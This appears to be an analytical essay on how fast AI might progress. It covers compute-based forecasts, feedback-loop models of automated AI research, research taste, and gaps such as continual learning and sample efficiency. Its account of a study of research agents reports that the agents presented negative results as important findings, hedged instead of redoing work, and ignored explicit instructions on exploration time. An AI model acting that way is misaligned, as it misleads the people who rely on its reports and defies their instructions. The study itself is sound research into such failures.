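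Davidson's best guess is that training AI to do all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training it to do a fifth of them. He considers anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, crossing the 10,000-fold gap would take eight years. A fuller model with more obstacles lengthens this to about 12 years, but letting AI help with the research shortens it to about five. When he varied the uncertain inputs at random, the median was about three years, and the middle 80% of results ran from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

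At the recent growth rate of about tenfold a year, effective compute would cross a 10,000-fold gap in four years without any further acceleration.

All these figures depend on the assumption that present methods, improved and scaled up, can eventually do every cognitive task. If those methods lack something essential, AI might stop at 60% of tasks until somebody finds it, and nobody could predict when from trends in compute. Davidson also leaves out data and most delays in deploying AI, so his estimates are more useful for forecasting compute-limited progress than progress in general.

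### Why an acceleration can stall

AI research has weak links of its own. Cunningham and colleagues consider a laboratory whose training depends on two processes, each with its own efficiency. The compute costs add up, so total efficiency A obeys

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Suppose AI can improve only A₂, and both efficiencies start at 2. Total efficiency then starts at 1. The table shows how it changes as A₂ rises.

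| Improvement in A₂ | Total efficiency | Share of compute used by the improving process |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50% |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 33% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 9% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 1% |
| Unlimited | 2 | 0% |

The share in the last column is also the percentage by which total efficiency rises when A₂ improves by 1%, so it determines how much of each gain feeds back into better AI.

An acceleration can therefore begin and then die out, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Work on A₂ speeds up by itself when the strength of the feedback loop is above 1. Suppose the strength would be 2.4 if every gain in A₂ raised total efficiency by the same percentage. At the start, half of each gain carries through, so the strength is 1.2. After A₂ has doubled, only a third carries through, and the strength drops to 0.8.

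The size of a spurt depends on which process AI can improve. If that process used 90% of the compute at the start, total efficiency could rise tenfold. A natural ceiling can also end a spurt. Software that already gets half of a chip's maximum speed can at most double its speed on that chip. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as running existing models more efficiently, and less with new network designs.

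In Cunningham and colleagues' model, only "narrow" capabilities, which speed up AI research, count toward the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. "Broad" capabilities, which raise economic output, do not, so AI research could accelerate while most businesses noticed little change. The researchers admit that this division is much too clean, since progress in easily checked work may carry over to other work. But if they are broadly right, national growth figures would be a poor early warning of an acceleration in AI labs.

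### Strong on verifiable tasks, but without research taste

Mathematics offers the best test of AI that can solve problems but may be unable to identify which ones are worth solving. Ord's *Mathematics is Much More than Proof* describes AI's rapid progress in 2026. Early in the year, AI proved some minor conjectures. In May it disproved a well-known conjecture about how many pairs among n points can be exactly one unit apart, and in August OpenAI published ten proofs in mathematics and computer science. Patel adds that OpenAI says its system took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize.

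Ord sees very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open new fields. He points out that there are more mathematical statements short enough to fit on one line of a journal than particles in the observable universe. A machine that settled one every microsecond would not reach the problem of points before the stars burned out. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without first listing the unimportant ones. Ord knows of no good benchmark for this skill, so developers have no obvious reward to train it with.

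Ord values new fields even more. He says someone could have explained the main ideas of curved, fractal and higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. He allows that AI might learn to do such work very soon. His evidence that it can't yet is that nobody has demonstrated it, but nobody has devised a good way to look for it either.

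AI without taste could still deliver a great deal of mathematics, because people have already posed many questions they think are important, including the famous conjectures. After AI had worked through the approachable ones, progress would depend more on people finding new questions. Ord thinks that proofs within a field bring diminishing returns after the first few decades, until a new field opens up more possibilities.

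Patel argues that AI research depends much less than mathematics on the ability to come up with new concepts. Mathematicians want to understand, so a new concept can be worth more to them than a long list of proofs. AI companies mainly want to know whether a change makes training more efficient or a model more capable, and they have made great progress without much new theory. Working through many unoriginal ideas would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics. Patel now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, whereas earlier in 2026 he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away.

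His comparison is persuasive about deep questions, but research taste also includes deciding which ideas deserve a large experiment. If a laboratory can run 1,000 large experiments a year and one idea in 100 works, it finds 10 improvements. Researchers who chose better, so that one idea in ten worked, would find 100 with the same chips. A laboratory without their judgement would need ten times the compute to find as many. Checking a formal proof takes little compute, but the only sure test of a new training method may be a large training run.

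AI seems to have some of this judgement. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But choosing the next step in an existing project is easier than choosing the project, and Anthropic was assessing its own model.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on whole research projects. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given unfamiliar kinds of data. Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and additional chips for experiments. At least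 one author of each paper then graded the result as a conference reviewer would.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did not get stuck in a loop of errors, although nine of 11 collaborators had predicted they would. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6.

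The agents began with ideas much like the original authors'. They dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests and presented negative results as important findings. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. AI reviewers repeatedly told them that the drafts weren't good enough and found many of the faults that the human reviewers later criticised. The agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again.

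Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work. They might also have preferred their own approach to the question. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, nearly all the same failures appeared. The original authors had spent months on their questions, but lack of time doesn't explain much of the agents' failure, because the agents stopped with time and money left.

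The result is good evidence that AI in mid-2026 could do research engineering but could not run an open-ended project. It is weaker evidence against Patel, because outsiders don't know how much progress at the leading companies depends on such projects. If most of that progress comes from improving well-defined measures, agents like these could speed it up considerably.

In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert agrees with Patel about the engineering. He expects models to become superhuman at programming large groups of chips within a few years. He thinks that in two to three years AI could automate pretraining research, at least on network designs and data for the current class of models. This would make experiments much easier and AI much cheaper. But he doesn't expect it to make the models "dramatically different in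 nature", and he thinks good ideas will become more valuable as engineering gets easier.

Patel expects many improvements to add up to superintelligence, while Lambert, writing a month earlier, expects better and cheaper versions of today's models. Much of the progress Lambert forecasts would be fast but temporary, because the easiest efficiency gains run out as software approaches the limits of the chips. Kirgis and colleagues' findings fit his view, but they can't show whether better versions of today's models would acquire taste anyway.

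### Expert, but without continual learning

Suppose AI matched the best specialists at release but never improved with experience. It could do any job in which a written brief supplied everything specific to the case, such as reviewing a scan, proving a theorem or writing a program to a clear specification. It would do worse in jobs where people become valuable by staying for years.

If an AI couldn't learn on the job, written notes could make up for much of what it lacked. An employee who learned one lesson every working day would have about 250 after a year. At 100 words each, they would come to 25,000 words, which a current model can easily read at once. Notes wouldn't capture knowledge that people can't write down, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is about to get worse.

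If AI couldn't learn on the job, science might suffer less than many other kinds of work, because scientists already record their methods and results. An AI researcher could begin each day by reading the previous day's experiments. If developers trained a new model on such records every six months, the next training run would start an average of three months after a lesson was recorded, and the new model would be ready once that run finished. Such AI could plausibly transform research while a hospital or a family business still relied on its experienced staff. It would struggle most with research that depends on skills nobody has described, or on private knowledge that customers won't let developers use for training.

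### Capable, but poor in sample efficiency

AI that needed far more examples than a person does could still become expert wherever examples were plentiful. Since all copies share the same training, the training cost per worker would depend on how many people do the job. If expert examples for one occupation cost $100 million and a million people work in it, the training would cost $100 for each worker it could replace. For a speciality with 500 practitioners, the same spending would come to $200,000 per worker.

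Such AI would probably spread through common occupations and leave many rare ones to people, some of which might be bottlenecks. A chip factory could automate its accounts and customer service and still depend on a few engineers who know how to fix one machine. Money would help even less with a new disease or an unexplained experimental result, because nobody could yet have collected thousands of examples.

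Synthetic data may not solve this problem outside mathematics and software. According to Transformer, sceptics see a catch-22 because models would have to understand messy real situations before they could generate realistic examples to learn from. Patel suspects that developers will need "mind-stretching amounts" of recorded expert work in every field. His forecast for 2030 is hard to reconcile with this unless automated research removes the need for those recordings.

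Tom Davidson expects this, but Tom Reed thinks new paradigms are "precisely the kind of thing" an automated researcher would be worse at. Neither has direct evidence, since nobody has automated AI research. Reed's doubt is about taste as much as data, and the agents' tendency to abandon ambitious ideas gives it some support.

### Fully capable on a computer, but not in the physical world

AI that could do everything an expert can do remotely would have all the abilities needed for AI software research. It would need people to build chips and data centres, but not to choose or interpret experiments. Of these four kinds of partial AI, it could most easily become superintelligent while the rest of the economy changed slowly. Whether it did would depend on the strength of the feedback loop and the supply of chips.

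The first effect on output might range from the 18% in Jones and Tonetti's calculation to nearly 80% if all the freed resources were equally useful elsewhere. AI could help raise the figure by guiding people through unfamiliar work. Davidson counts any part of a job that happens in the brain as cognitive, including how a plumber makes sense of what he sees. A former office worker with a camera and an earpiece could perhaps do some repairs under AI's instructions, but would still need practice to develop dexterity and strength.

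Science would also speed up unevenly. Chan and colleagues point out that even AI far beyond human ability would have to wait for experiments, specialised materials and regulatory approval. They note that AI could help people design both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to each patient. AI confined to computers could therefore increase some physical dangers faster than it increased protection from them.

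Better robots could remove the limit. AI could design them and train their software in simulation, but many people doubt that a learning method developed entirely on computers would work in the physical world. Testing one would require real robots, and learning from their failures would take time.

### Could partial AI discover what it lacks?

A system can find a method that produces an ability without having that ability itself. Someone has to notice the lack and propose remedies, and there must be a practical way to tell whether a remedy has worked. Researchers have already named continual learning and sample efficiency as weaknesses, so AI wouldn't need much taste to choose them as targets.

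The cost of testing could decide whether a search succeeds. Suppose one candidate method in a million works. At $100 per test, finding one that works would cost about $100 million on average, which a large AI company could afford. At $10,000 per test, it would cost about $10 billion, or a fifth of OpenAI's planned spending on compute in 2026. Better judgement about where to look could greatly reduce either sum. If a method worked only in large models, cheap tests on small models would miss it, no matter how many candidates AI tried.

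Sample efficiency is probably the easiest of the missing abilities to search for, because researchers can train a small model on a fixed number of examples and measure what it has learned. Continual learning takes longer to test, because a method has to preserve old skills through many rounds of new experience. Cunningham and colleagues think that AI with only narrow abilities might find both at once while trying to raise benchmark scores. A sample-efficient method that let models keep learning after deployment could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

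The agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study would have been poor at such a search. They gave up their boldest ideas after tests too weak to justify doing so, and a new learning method may well perform badly in its first version. People could set stricter rules for when an agent may reject an idea, but these agents also ignored explicit instructions about how long to explore.

Research taste is harder to test, since the value of a research question may take years to appear. A reliable judge of research would let developers reward agents for better choices. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents' own AI reviewer rejected every draft, as the human experts did. That looks promising, but both projects produced bad papers, so the study didn't test whether the reviewer could recognise a good one.
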